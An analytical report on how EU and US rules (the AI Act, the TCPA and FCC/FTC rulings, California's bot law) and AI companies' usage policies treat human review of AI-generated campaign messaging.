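Under the draft, the Commission also assesses AI systems that work together as one system, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts. For example, a party might approve an email template with gaps, then use one program to write a different paragraph for each voter and another to send the emails. This combined system doesn't resemble the excluded drafting tool, because nobody at the party reviews or delivers the individual paragraphs. If the emails aim to win votes, the system is probably high-risk.

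### What the critics want changed

The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of democracy-support organisations, had warned that the need to show intention would make it very difficult to bring any application under point 8(b). In *Intentionality Unlocked*, EPD welcomes the draft guidelines and finds their scope much broader than expected, but it still wants several changes.

The draft excludes research agencies that use AI to analyze voter data if they do so only to inform the public or other interested parties. EPD argues that the same analysis is often used for microtargeting, as in the work of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. EPD would include an analytical system whenever its output is used directly in attempts to influence voters.

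The argument is persuasive as policy, because choosing which voters receive a message can matter as much as its wording. But the act itself excludes systems whose output people don't directly see, and guidelines can't remove that exclusion. The Commission can already treat analysis and delivery software as one system when a provider combines them. If a strategist instead reads a report from one tool and types the chosen audience into another, the first tool would probably remain outside point 8(b). To change that, the Commission would have to amend Annex III, which it can do only under certain conditions.

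EPD infers from the draft that a general-purpose chatbot with no safeguard against election questions may count as a voter advice tool. It also asks the Commission to say so explicitly and to specify which safeguards are sufficient. This would help AI companies as well as voters, because "sufficient" is currently too vague for a company to test its product against.

EPD's third request is a separate entry for recommender systems that a company has tuned to promote or suppress election content. The draft mentions specialised recommenders only in connection with political advertisements. EPD lists tools that generate campaign material among the exclusions but does not object to excluding them, so its proposals would not address the problem of the single click.

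### What high-risk status requires

Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Under Article 14, a campaign worker overseeing a persuasive chatbot must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves strangely and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to ignore or reverse an answer and stop the system safely. The article also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not do much to reduce it.

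The deployer's main duties are in Article 26. A party using the chatbot would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to monitor the system and suspend it if it had reason to think that using it as instructed presented a serious risk. It would also have to keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer must also tell people if a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

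Neither article requires a person to approve each message, so a human on the loop may be enough. The list of what an overseer needs is close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, and it would disqualify someone with no power to change anything. But the list doesn't include time. A deployer could argue that two people with the right training are overseeing 5,000 conversations, and an authority would have to decide whether "support" and "effectively" rule that out. Article 14 doesn't limit the number of conversations per overseer or require a test of how many errors an overseer catches. Whether anyone can watch so many live conversations is a separate, practical problem.

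These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. France's presidential election in April 2027 will therefore take place before they apply.

Under Article 111, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. Texting companies update their chatbots often, so the exception may not last long for any one product. But a vendor and an authority could easily disagree over whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant design change.

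The guidelines are also unfinished. EPD expected the Commission to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but in early December the May draft was still the latest public version. Campaigns and vendors can use the draft's examples for planning, but the treatment of drafting tools could still change.

### When review replaces a label

The AI Act's labelling rule gives campaigns a more immediate reason to have people review AI-generated text. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

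The exception covers only text. A deepfake video of an opponent needs a disclosure even if the campaign has reviewed it. If the campaign reviews a written post, it may not have to disclose that AI was involved, and readers may have no other notice of it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, politics and democratic processes are matters of public interest, so an AI-written article on a candidate's website about her opponent's tax votes would normally fall under the rule. A slogan alone might not, because very short texts that convey no real knowledge, opinion or fact don't inform the public.

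It is less clear whether the labelling rule covers email. A text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. Private correspondence and messages to a small closed group do not count. A newsletter that anyone can subscribe to looks like publication, but a message that software has written for one voter looks more like correspondence, even if 40,000 other people receive their own versions. If authorities treat such messages as correspondence, the rule could fail to cover mass personalised messaging, where individual review is least likely.

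Under the Commission's standard for human review, one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. The alternative is editorial control, which requires someone with authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check isn't enough, nor is a written editorial policy that nobody applies, a review by another AI system or a quick approval without engaging with the content.

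By this standard, the communications director who compares each claim in an advertisement with its source has reviewed it. The volunteer with 12 seconds doesn't have time to check the facts, so her approval doesn't count as review. A candidate who reads every word and approves the message because it matches her views has not done enough unless she or someone else has verified the claims.

The exception also stops applying if AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, so approving a template doesn't cover paragraphs that software adds later. An adviser wrote Ala Stanford's questionnaire answers and a chatbot then shortened them. If a European candidate published answers produced this way, someone would have to check the shortened version, because shortening an answer can change its meaning. Otherwise, the campaign would probably have to label it.

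When a campaign hires outside consultants, who must comply depends on who controls the use of AI. A campaign remains the deployer if contractors operate an AI system on its behalf and under its control. But the Commission says that a company is not a deployer if it merely orders an advertisement from an agency and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. If the same reasoning applies to politics, the labelling duty would stay with the consultant. A party that never asks how its consultants work might then have fewer duties than one that supervises them closely.

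Breaking the labelling rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Authorities must consider the seriousness of the breach, so a small campaign that forgets a label is unlikely to face a fine near the maximum.

The European Commission approved the content of these guidelines on 20 July 2026, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted, although it offered them in only 23 of the EU's 24 official languages. The delay doesn't affect Article 50 itself, which has applied since August.

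### What counts as proof of review

A voluntary code of practice explains how deployers can show that they meet the labelling rules. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text on 10 June. According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, the Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, have recognised the code as a suitable way to show compliance.

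Media organisations that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories, which would include most parties and campaigns, must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, and outline the procedures and staff that ensure adequate review. The contact details must be public.

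The final code does not require signatories to document each review, although they may record extra information. The first draft would have required deployers that used the exception to keep logs identifying the human reviewer and the date of approval, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*.

There are reasonable arguments for the lighter version. Logging every short article would burden a small organisation, and a name and date wouldn't show that the reviewer had checked any facts. The code also aims to protect editorial independence and journalists' sources. But without a log, an authority may struggle to tell whether anyone read a particular post. The organisation could provide an accurate policy, staff list and name of the person responsible even if nobody had read the post before it went out.

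This matters more because a campaign that claims to have reviewed a text can use the exception to remove the label, so readers don't learn that AI wrote it and have no obvious reason to ask about the review. The public contact details do give them someone to question if they become suspicious. To prove its claim, a campaign would have to keep its own review log, recording what people reviewed, when, for how long and with what result.

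Campaigns that don't sign the code must show compliance another way. The European Commission suggests that they compare their measures with those in the code, and warns that authorities will probably ask them for more information. But a campaign that matched the code without signing it would not have to log each review either.

### Targeting, records and automated decisions

Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages that a campaign produces and distributes itself as well as those it pays others to carry. A campaign may use personal data to select an audience for online political advertising only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or ethnic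 origin.

These restrictions apply whether a person or an AI system selects the audience, so human review doesn't remove them. Newsletters and similar messages to a party's members and subscribers are exempt, unless the party uses their personal data to choose which of them receive a message or to tailor what it says. An AI-written email that varies with each supporter's interests would therefore need a closer legal check than a newsletter sent unchanged to everyone.

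Campaigns and companies that use personal data to target online political ads must tell viewers whether AI helped to target or deliver the ads. They must also publish a policy on their methods, record the techniques and parameters they used, and assess the risks to people's rights each year. Companies that provide political advertising services must keep basic records of each job, including who paid and how much, for seven years. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. An investigator could therefore find out who paid for an AI-targeted ad long after the system's logs had been deleted.

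These rules concern money, data and targeting, and none of them requires a person to check whether an advertisement is true. Meta and Google cited the regulation when they stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, which reduced the market it covers.

Data protection law comes closer to defining good human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve the computer's decision.

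EU data protection authorities rejected that approach in guidance from 2018. They said human involvement must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't meet the test.

The Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The ruling depended on how much influence the score had in practice, even though a person or another organisation took the final step.

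The main limit of this test is that it will rarely apply to campaigns, because receiving one fundraising email instead of another doesn't usually affect someone as seriously as being refused a loan. Unusually intrusive targeting, or targeting that exploits a known vulnerability, might come closer to that threshold. If software ranks 100,000 voters and a staff member approves the list without opening it, her involvement is not meaningful under data protection law, but in most cases Article 22 would not require meaningful involvement.

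## What happened when US rules turned on a human act?

The EU's exception for reviewed text took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how campaigns respond to it. American telephone law provides an older test. Companies argued that two technologies, peer-to-peer texting and soundboard calls, should be exempt from limits on automated calling because a person took part in every message or call. This history shows what happens to the person's role when a business can avoid a legal duty by keeping someone involved. It can't show whether reviewers catch errors, because the limits protect people from unwanted calls, not false ones.

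### A button for every text

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) requires callers to get the recipient's prior express consent before calling a mobile phone with an "autodialer" or an artificial or prerecorded voice, except in emergencies and a few other cases. It also covers texts, and it applies to political messages as well as sales. The law firm WSGR puts the damages at $500 to $1,500 per call or text, so a campaign that unlawfully texted 100,000 people could in theory owe at least $50 million.

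The act defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. Before 2021, courts disagreed about whether the definition covered equipment that automatically dialled numbers from an existing list. Campaigns text from lists of voters, so if list dialling counted, they needed either each voter's consent or a way to show that their dialling wasn't automatic.

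Peer-to-peer platforms offered such a way. The campaign supplies a list and a script, the software fills in each name and number, and a volunteer presses "send" for each text. In 2018 the P2P Alliance, a coalition of companies and groups that provide or use these platforms, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to confirm that the texts fell outside the restrictions. Its supporters included the Republican National Committee, the civil rights group NAACP and Vote.org, which encourages people to vote.

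The FCC's consumer bureau agreed in June 2020 that a platform is not an autodialer, provided it can't send a text without a person "actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one" (*Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*, 2020). The test is what the equipment can do, so a platform that could also send texts by itself would apparently fail, even if a campaign never used that feature. The bureau didn't decide whether any real platform passed, because it lacked the facts to check the alliance's description.

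Consumer groups led by the National Consumer Law Center had objected that these platforms sent huge numbers of texts in very little time, making the human part "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless". A volunteer sending 2,000 texts an hour would have 1.8 seconds for each, enough to read about seven words. Ten volunteers at that pace could text 100,000 voters in five hours, so requiring a person would hardly slow the campaign down.

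The bureau considered speed irrelevant because the legal definition depends on what equipment can do without human intervention, not on how many calls it can make in a short time. It added that Congress never meant to stop every type of call, so nobody "evades" the act by using equipment that the definition doesn't cover. This reading is reasonable, and to set a speed limit the bureau would have had to pick a number that Congress hadn't chosen.

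The bureau's reasoning was weaker on two points. It cited a 1992 decision that speed dialling is not autodialling, but the FCC had reached that decision because speed dialling doesn't generate random or sequential numbers, which has little to do with how much a person must do. The bureau also called the volume of texts "not probative" in one paragraph and "not determinative" in another. It makes sense that volume can't settle whether a system is automatic, but "not probative" means that sending a million texts a day would be no evidence at all, which is much harder to accept.

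The test also didn't depend on what the sender could decide. The alliance said that senders could edit the script or write their own message, while the consumer groups believed that volunteers had no say over the words, the timing or the recipients. The bureau didn't need to resolve this disagreement, because under its test a volunteer who couldn't change any of the wording would still count as the person sending the text.

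A month later, six organisations asked the full FCC to reverse the bureau. The National Consumer Law Center's *Application for Review of Action Taken Pursuant to Delegated Authority* (2020) cites one vendor advertising 200 texts a minute (0.3 seconds each) and another advertising 1,500 an hour (2.4 seconds each). The groups argued that the volunteer seemed to serve only to avoid the law.

They relied heavily on *Duran v. La Boom Disco*, in which a federal appeals court had held a few months earlier that clicking "send" in a texting program isn't the same as dialling a number. The court reasoned that if a click counted as dialling, hardly any system would be automatic, since somebody always has to switch it on. The comparison was inexact because the court was concerned with systems that could send thousands of texts at once, whereas a peer-to-peer platform needs a click for each text.

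Another of the groups' arguments fits the bureau's test better. When a recipient texts "stop", a typical platform confirms the request immediately, without anyone pressing a button. The groups took this as proof that the system could send texts by itself.

### The Supreme Court changes the question

In April 2021 the Supreme Court's decision in *Facebook v. Duguid* removed most of the reason for the dispute. The case concerned unwanted texts that Facebook had automatically sent to a number in its database. Shanor explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that the court unanimously held that an autodialer must be able to store or produce numbers with a random or sequential number generator. Facebook's system didn't use one, so it was not an autodialer, even though no person had sent the texts.

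The same reasoning covers most campaign texting. If a campaign's equipment takes numbers from a voter list and has no number generator, the campaign can automate every text without breaking the autodialer rule, so the human-intervention test now matters very little for texts to listed voters. In a footnote, the court also declined to make the law depend on how much automation is too much, because every device needs some human intervention.

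The bureau's test could still matter for equipment that does generate numbers, but courts now have more freedom to reject it. In *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. Three justices dissented, according to *TCPA Tracker* (2025).

Other limits on campaign texts also apply whether or not a person presses "send". CTIA, the mobile industry's trade association, groups political campaigns with businesses instead of ordinary phone users in its guidelines, partly because their texts are automated and repetitive. The National Consumer Law Center reported that the industry required consent before peer-to-peer systems could use its bulk-texting services, even if a person sent each text. Federal do-not-call rules depend on a message's purpose. Faegre Drinker's *Court Finds Political Texts Were Not Solicitations,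 Dismisses Do Not Call Claim* (2025) describes a suit against CampaignSidekick, a voter-outreach vendor, in which the do-not-call claim failed because the texts weren't solicitations. The law firm warns that political texts with different content could count as solicitations.

Even so, the Republican strategist whom Javaid interviewed in 2026 said that a person still sends the first text in almost all cases. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason. Damages are at least $500 per text, and paying someone to click for a few hours costs little by comparison, so it would make sense even for a campaign that expected no benefit from having a person look at the texts.

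### Operators who play recordings

Soundboard technology lets a call-centre operator talk to someone by playing recorded clips. The operator listens, chooses a clip to reply with, and can break in with her own voice. The industry argued that recordings ensured accurate information and disclaimers, and gave work to people whose accent or disability might otherwise make them hard for customers to understand.

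The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates telemarketing, amended its rules in 2008 to require written consent for sales calls that deliver a prerecorded message. Call Assistant, a telemarketing company, asked FTC staff whether this applied to soundboard calls. The company said its operators heard every word the other person said, decided how to respond, could interrupt a recording at any time and stayed with each call from beginning to end.

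In September 2009 the staff accepted the technology. They reasoned that the rule was meant for calls in which no live person controlled the conversation, and that soundboard calls were "virtually indistinguishable" from calls with live operators. They warned in their letter that the opinion applied only if the company's practices matched its description of them, and that it didn't bind the commission.

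The staff's reasoning required far more of the person than the bureau's later test for texting did. An operator who hears everything and chooses each response has the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. But the staff relied only on the company's account of how operators worked, and the letter didn't require anyone to keep checking it.

The D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) recounts people's complaints to the FTC that the recordings didn't answer their questions, that nobody stepped in when they asked for a human and that calls ended when they asked something. It also describes evidence gathered by FTC staff that some companies routinely had operators hold separate conversations with several people at once. An operator can't hear every word when three people on different calls are talking at the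 same time. Meanwhile, these companies were using the 2009 letter to defend themselves against consumers' lawsuits.

At a meeting in February 2016, trade group representatives acknowledged that soundboard operators frequently handled several calls at a time. One of them said that no call centre would use the technology if the FTC limited operators to one call each, because the investment paid off only if each operator could handle more. The advantages the industry had claimed, such as accurate disclaimers, were apparently not worth the cost by themselves. Companies therefore had a financial reason to reduce the human attention that had persuaded the FTC's staff.

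In November 2016 the staff withdrew their earlier opinion, effective May 2017. They reasoned that many soundboard calls were not normal conversations with a live person, and that the rule covers any sales call that "delivers a prerecorded message", which soundboard calls do.

The *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2017) explains that, for this second reason, FTC staff would have reached the same conclusion even if companies had kept to one call per operator. An operator could still press a button to play a sales message, ask the person to say "yes" and pass anyone interested to a salesperson. The person called would notice little difference between that and a computer playing the message.

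The Soundboard Association, a trade group, argued that the FTC should punish the companies that misused the technology and leave the others alone. The argument has some merit, because phone records can show how many calls an operator handles at once, and an operator with one caller might have provided the conversation that Call Assistant described. But the industry had already told the FTC that nobody would pay for one operator per call. The association sued and lost in the trial court. The D.C. Circuit then dismissed the case because a staff letter isn't a final decision by the agency, so it never ruled on whether the staff had read the rule correctly.

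The FTC's telemarketing rule covered sales calls and calls by for-profit companies raising money for charities, so it did not apply when a campaign used soundboard to ask for votes. The TCPA covers more kinds of calls, and in December 2020 the FCC's consumer bureau applied it to soundboard too. JD Supra's *New Year, New Rules* quotes the bureau's reason, that "soundboard callers use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message".

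Within six months, therefore, the same bureau had decided that texts sent by pressing a button fell outside one part of the TCPA, but that recordings played by pressing a button were still covered by another. The decisions are consistent because the bureau read the autodialer provision as depending on whether a machine can dial without a person, while the voice provision depends on what the caller plays. They show how much the legal effect of the same action can depend on a rule's wording.

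### AI voices

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, about 10,000 residents received calls in an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice. The following month, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the TCPA's limits on artificial voices cover AI technologies that generate human voices. *Duguid* had not changed those limits. According to a summary on LexBlog, the FCC specified that the limits apply even if a live agent on the call controls the voice and makes it seem that she is speaking.

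Suppose a candidate approves every word of a message in an AI copy of her voice, and a staff member listens to each call and chooses the replies. Under the ruling, the campaign still needs the recipients' consent to call their mobile phones, and the staff member's involvement can't replace it. The ruling doesn't ban AI voices or require anyone to check what they say.

The ruling covers voices, not text. When a campaign sends AI-written texts to numbers from a voter list, usually neither the voice limits nor the autodialer rule applies. A campaign may therefore need consent to use an AI voice that a person closely supervises, but not to hold an AI text conversation that nobody is watching. That is odd if the goal is oversight, but it makes more sense for a law about unwanted calls, since a ringing phone is more intrusive than a text.

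Texts that contain recordings are a harder case. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, a phone subscriber sued over unwanted political texts with videos attached. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in January 2026 that the texts counted as calls but did not break the prerecorded-voice rule, because the recipient had to press play. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026) says the majority treated pressing play as an "intervening step". Judge Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the text and its automatically downloaded video were a single call that used a prerecorded voice.

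This time, the human act that excused the sender was the recipient's choice to play the video. EPIC's *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026) criticises the decision. EPIC, a privacy group, had argued in the case that such texts were prohibited. The majority has a point that an unplayed video is less intrusive than a recorded voice on the phone. But a campaign could now text voters a video with an AI-generated voice, as long as they have to press play themselves.

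The FCC (2024) also proposed rules, published that September under the same title as its ruling. They would define an "AI-generated call" to include voice and text. When asking for consent, callers would have to tell people that it might cover AI-generated content. They would also have to disclose an AI voice during the call. For texts, the consent notice would apply only to messages from an autodialer, so after *Duguid* it would not cover most texts to voter lists. The FCC does not appear to have adopted any of these rules, and none of the proposed disclosures would require human review.

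On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to loosen the existing limits by letting political groups make unsolicited calls to mobile phones with artificial or prerecorded voices. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of "a huge opportunity for abuse" just before the election. Comments closed on 19 October. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

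### How much of an account is a person?

California's 2018 bot law, which took effect in July 2019, defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The law prohibits using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to mislead them about the content of a message and influence their vote. It has a similar ban for sales. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the law.

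This definition depends on how much a person contributes to an account, so one handwritten post a month wouldn't stop an otherwise automated account from being a bot. But the law doesn't give a figure for "substantially all". If software writes 900 of an account's 1,000 weekly replies and a volunteer writes the rest, a campaign could argue that the account isn't a bot because a tenth of its activity is human. A voter who receives one of the 900 can't tell from that share whether the reply was automated.

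It is also unclear when a post is "the result of a person". If AI writes a reply and a volunteer approves it without reading it, a court might attribute the reply to her because it wouldn't have appeared without her approval, or to the software because she neither wrote nor read it. The definition was easier to apply in 2018, when a typical political bot repeated or shared material without anyone approving each post. The law also covers only public-facing websites and applications, so it probably doesn't reach ordinary text messages.

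### Counting the click or judging the contribution

Imagine that AI writes replies to voters and a volunteer presses "send" on each after 1.8 seconds. The effect of her click depends on which approach a regulator takes:

| Approach | What matters | Effect of the click |
|---|---|---|
| FCC bureau on texting, 2020 | Whether the equipment can send without a person | Keeps the texts outside the autodialer rule, if the system can't send without her |
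| *Facebook v. Duguid*, 2021 | Whether the equipment uses a number generator | None, if the numbers come from a list |
| FTC staff on soundboard, 2009 | Whether a person follows the conversation and controls the replies | Not enough, because she has no time to do either |
| FCC on AI voices, 2024 | Whether the voice is artificial | None, if software speaks the replies |
| California's bot law | How much of the account's activity results from a person | Unclear |

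A rule that requires a human action is easy to apply. A regulator can check whether the software needs a click, and a campaign can find out in advance whether it complies. But a business can keep the action while removing everything that made it useful. Vendors of peer-to-peer texting had a strong incentive to make each click as quick as possible. Candidates' statements that they approved an advertisement have a similar weakness, since they don't show how carefully the candidate checked it.

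Asking what the person contributed comes closer to the purpose of having her there, but it requires better evidence. The FTC's staff asked sensible questions in 2009, but they relied on a company's description and took seven years to change their minds. They might have noticed the problem sooner if their approval had depended on records of how many calls each operator handled at once. For AI-written texts, comparable records would show how many conversations a volunteer has open, how long she spends on each reply and whether she ever changes one. These records can't prove that she is thinking, but a volunteer who approves 2,000 replies an hour and changes none is very unlikely to be reviewing them.

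A regulator can also attach the duty to the message, whether or not a person is involved, as the FCC did with AI voices. Campaigns then can't avoid the duty by adding someone to press a button. But they also get no credit for careful review, so the rule gives them no reason to pay for it. This approach works well for consent, which a reviewer can't give on a voter's behalf, but it would work less well for accuracy, which a competent reviewer can improve.

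The click matters more now than it did in 2020. A volunteer sending a fixed script didn't need to read all 2,000 messages, because someone at the campaign could approve the wording once and the software changed only the name. If AI writes a new reply to each voter, the 1.8 seconds before the volunteer presses "send" may be the only time anyone at the campaign sees that reply.

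## What do AI companies and campaign organisations require?

AI companies and campaigns also set their own rules, which can be stricter than the law. For example, US law mostly lets a campaign send AI-written texts to a list of voters whether or not anyone reads them first, but OpenAI doesn't let campaigns use its products to write those texts, even if a person reads every one.

### OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging

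OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that explains the company's usage policies, bans the use of its services to produce or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers both implied support and direct appeals, and applies to consultants and ordinary supporters as well as official campaigns. Nobody may use OpenAI's tools to choose which voters or donors get a campaign message, run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public, or feed messages into another company's sending software. Messages tailored to individuals or groups break the rules "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

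OpenAI permits "human-directed work", such as writing internal memos, summarising polls and helping a person draft a speech, script or talking points for someone to deliver. A candidate can therefore use ChatGPT to help draft a speech on property taxes and deliver it to a million people on television, but her finance director can't use it to write twelve versions of an email on the same subject for twelve groups of donors.

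The policy is less clear about a single email or post. Its definition depends on scale, but the banned examples include campaign emails and posts without specifying a number. An update from October 2026 permits "everyday writing". OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messages or automates their distribution. By that test, a press officer could probably ask for help with one reply to a constituent. An email to 40,000 people would probably count as scaled messaging even if they all received the same text.

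OpenAI's help page says the ban is meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) gives the related reason that people are still developing norms for using AI in politics.

Neither reason concerns mistakes in individual messages. Suppose a campaign sends 400 versions of an appeal, each written for a different group's worries, and a careful reviewer has confirmed every fact. Voters would still be receiving a kind of persuasion that society hasn't decided whether to accept. The ban on reviewed messages therefore implies that review solves a different problem from the one OpenAI is worried about. It doesn't imply that reviewers are bad at catching errors, and OpenAI offers no evidence about that.

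The policy still gives people a role, but mainly as speakers. Someone who delivers a speech attaches her name and face to the words and can give only so many speeches in a day, which is closer to the "human-in-the-lead" arrangement than approving a queue of finished texts. But requiring a person to deliver the words has some of the same weakness as requiring a person to press "send". A candidate can read out a speech she has barely looked at, and the policy appears to permit 200 volunteers to read an AI-drafted phone script to thousands of voters.

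OpenAI also hasn't specified what would show that society has adapted, so campaigns can't tell when or how the ban might end. In the meantime, the ban applies whether or not a campaign checks its messages. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has an even broader rule. According to the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the company tells users not to generate images for political campaigns at all.

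### Anthropic's narrower rules

Anthropic, which makes Claude, once had a broader ban than OpenAI's current one. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited promoting a candidate, party or issue at any scale, including by asking for votes or money.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would replace its blanket ban because users had said it also limited policy research, civic education and political writing (*Usage policy update*, 2025). From 15 September 2025, the company instead prohibited political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved targeting voters.

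Anthropic has since dropped its specific ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", according to Rijo's comparison of the 2025 policy with its successor in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revisions as clarifications, but removing this clause changes what a campaign may do. The company published the new policy on 8 October 2026, but it took effect on 12 November, nine days after the US midterm elections, so the ban applied throughout the midterm campaign.

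Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the current version, now differs from OpenAI's rules on most of the things a campaign might want to do at scale:

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech that the candidate will deliver | Permits | Permits |
| Write tailored appeals to 40,000 donors | Bans, even with human review | Permits if they aren't deceptive, with no review required |
| Choose which voters get which message | Bans | Has no specific ban |
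| Run a chatbot that talks to voters | Bans | Permits if it discloses that it is AI |

Other clauses in Anthropic's policy may still restrict some targeting. For example, the policy prohibits using models to score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. A campaign that used Claude to rate voters by their online behaviour might break that rule.

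The policy does contain a fairly strict human-in-the-loop requirement. A qualified person must meaningfully review any "high-risk" recommendation, and have the authority to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it or anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one. Requiring both power and knowledge is close to what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

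But the requirement doesn't cover campaign messages. Anthropic's eleven high-risk areas include law, medicine, credit, housing and employment, but not campaigning. The aim is to protect individuals from bad advice or decisions about them, so a false statement about an opponent's voting record falls outside the requirement.

A campaign could still come under the requirement in unusual cases. Suppose a voter texts a campaign chatbot that she has a criminal conviction and asks whether she can vote. The bot may give general information about state law without a reviewer, but an answer about her own case looks like advice on her legal rights. A qualified person would have to check that answer before she received it. That is hardly possible for a bot that replies within 30 seconds, so the campaign would do better to pass the question to a person or refer her to the election office.

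A broader requirement might have applied until November 2026. Rijo notes that the 2025 policy classed automatically generated content published for an outside audience as high-risk, and so required human review and disclosure of AI use. The 2024 version listed this category under media and journalism, and required review only for advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affected individuals, so the category probably never covered a campaign's automated news page. The current policy doesn't include the category.

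Human review could still affect whether a campaign breaks one of Anthropic's other rules. The policy prohibits mass automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin, but doesn't define "automated". If a volunteer approves each AI-written email, the campaign could argue that the emails aren't automated and needn't mention AI. The policy also doesn't specify whether failing to mention AI counts as concealment. A campaign that discloses its use of AI avoids both questions.

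Review can also help a campaign to comply. Anthropic bans false or misleading information about candidates, parties and voting procedures, and the wording doesn't require intent to deceive. A campaign may therefore break the policy by accident if its chatbot invents a polling place. This gives the campaign a reason to check its material, but it can choose how. It can read every message, limit the chatbot's subjects or test it before launch. Such a ban encourages accuracy better than simply requiring approval, provided that someone notices the false information.

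### Rules that campaigns write for themselves

Campaigns' own policies ask for human review more directly. Defending Digital Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps American campaigns with cybersecurity, offers a sample for them to adapt (Fleming, in *Sample AI Use Policy*, warns against copying it unchanged). For political parties in South Africa, Media Monitoring Africa's *Guidelines for Using Generative AI* recommends topics that each party should cover in its own statement of principles. The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the national party organisation, has a policy for its staff, which Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* describes briefly. These differ considerably from one another and from the Biden campaign's 2024 rule:

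| Policy | Who reviews | What they review, and when | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden campaign, 2024 | A staff member | AI content in advertising, social media and similar copy, before use | Not reported |
| Defending Digital Campaigns sample | A person checks the content, and the campaign's AI lead or manager approves it | All AI-generated content, before publication | Immediate reporting, and discipline up to dismissal |
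| Media Monitoring Africa guidelines | Whoever the party names | The party's AI systems, at times the party chooses | Each party decides |
| DNC staff policy | Not reported | Not reported; the known rules concern which tools staff may use | Not reported |

The sample from Defending Digital Campaigns is the most detailed about review. Whoever uses AI for a document must double-check the facts and sources, then tell the reviewer that AI was involved and to what extent. A reviewer who knows that a chatbot wrote a paragraph can look for invented quotations, which she might not expect from a colleague. Someone senior enough to stop a message must give final approval, so the responsibility does not fall entirely on a volunteer.

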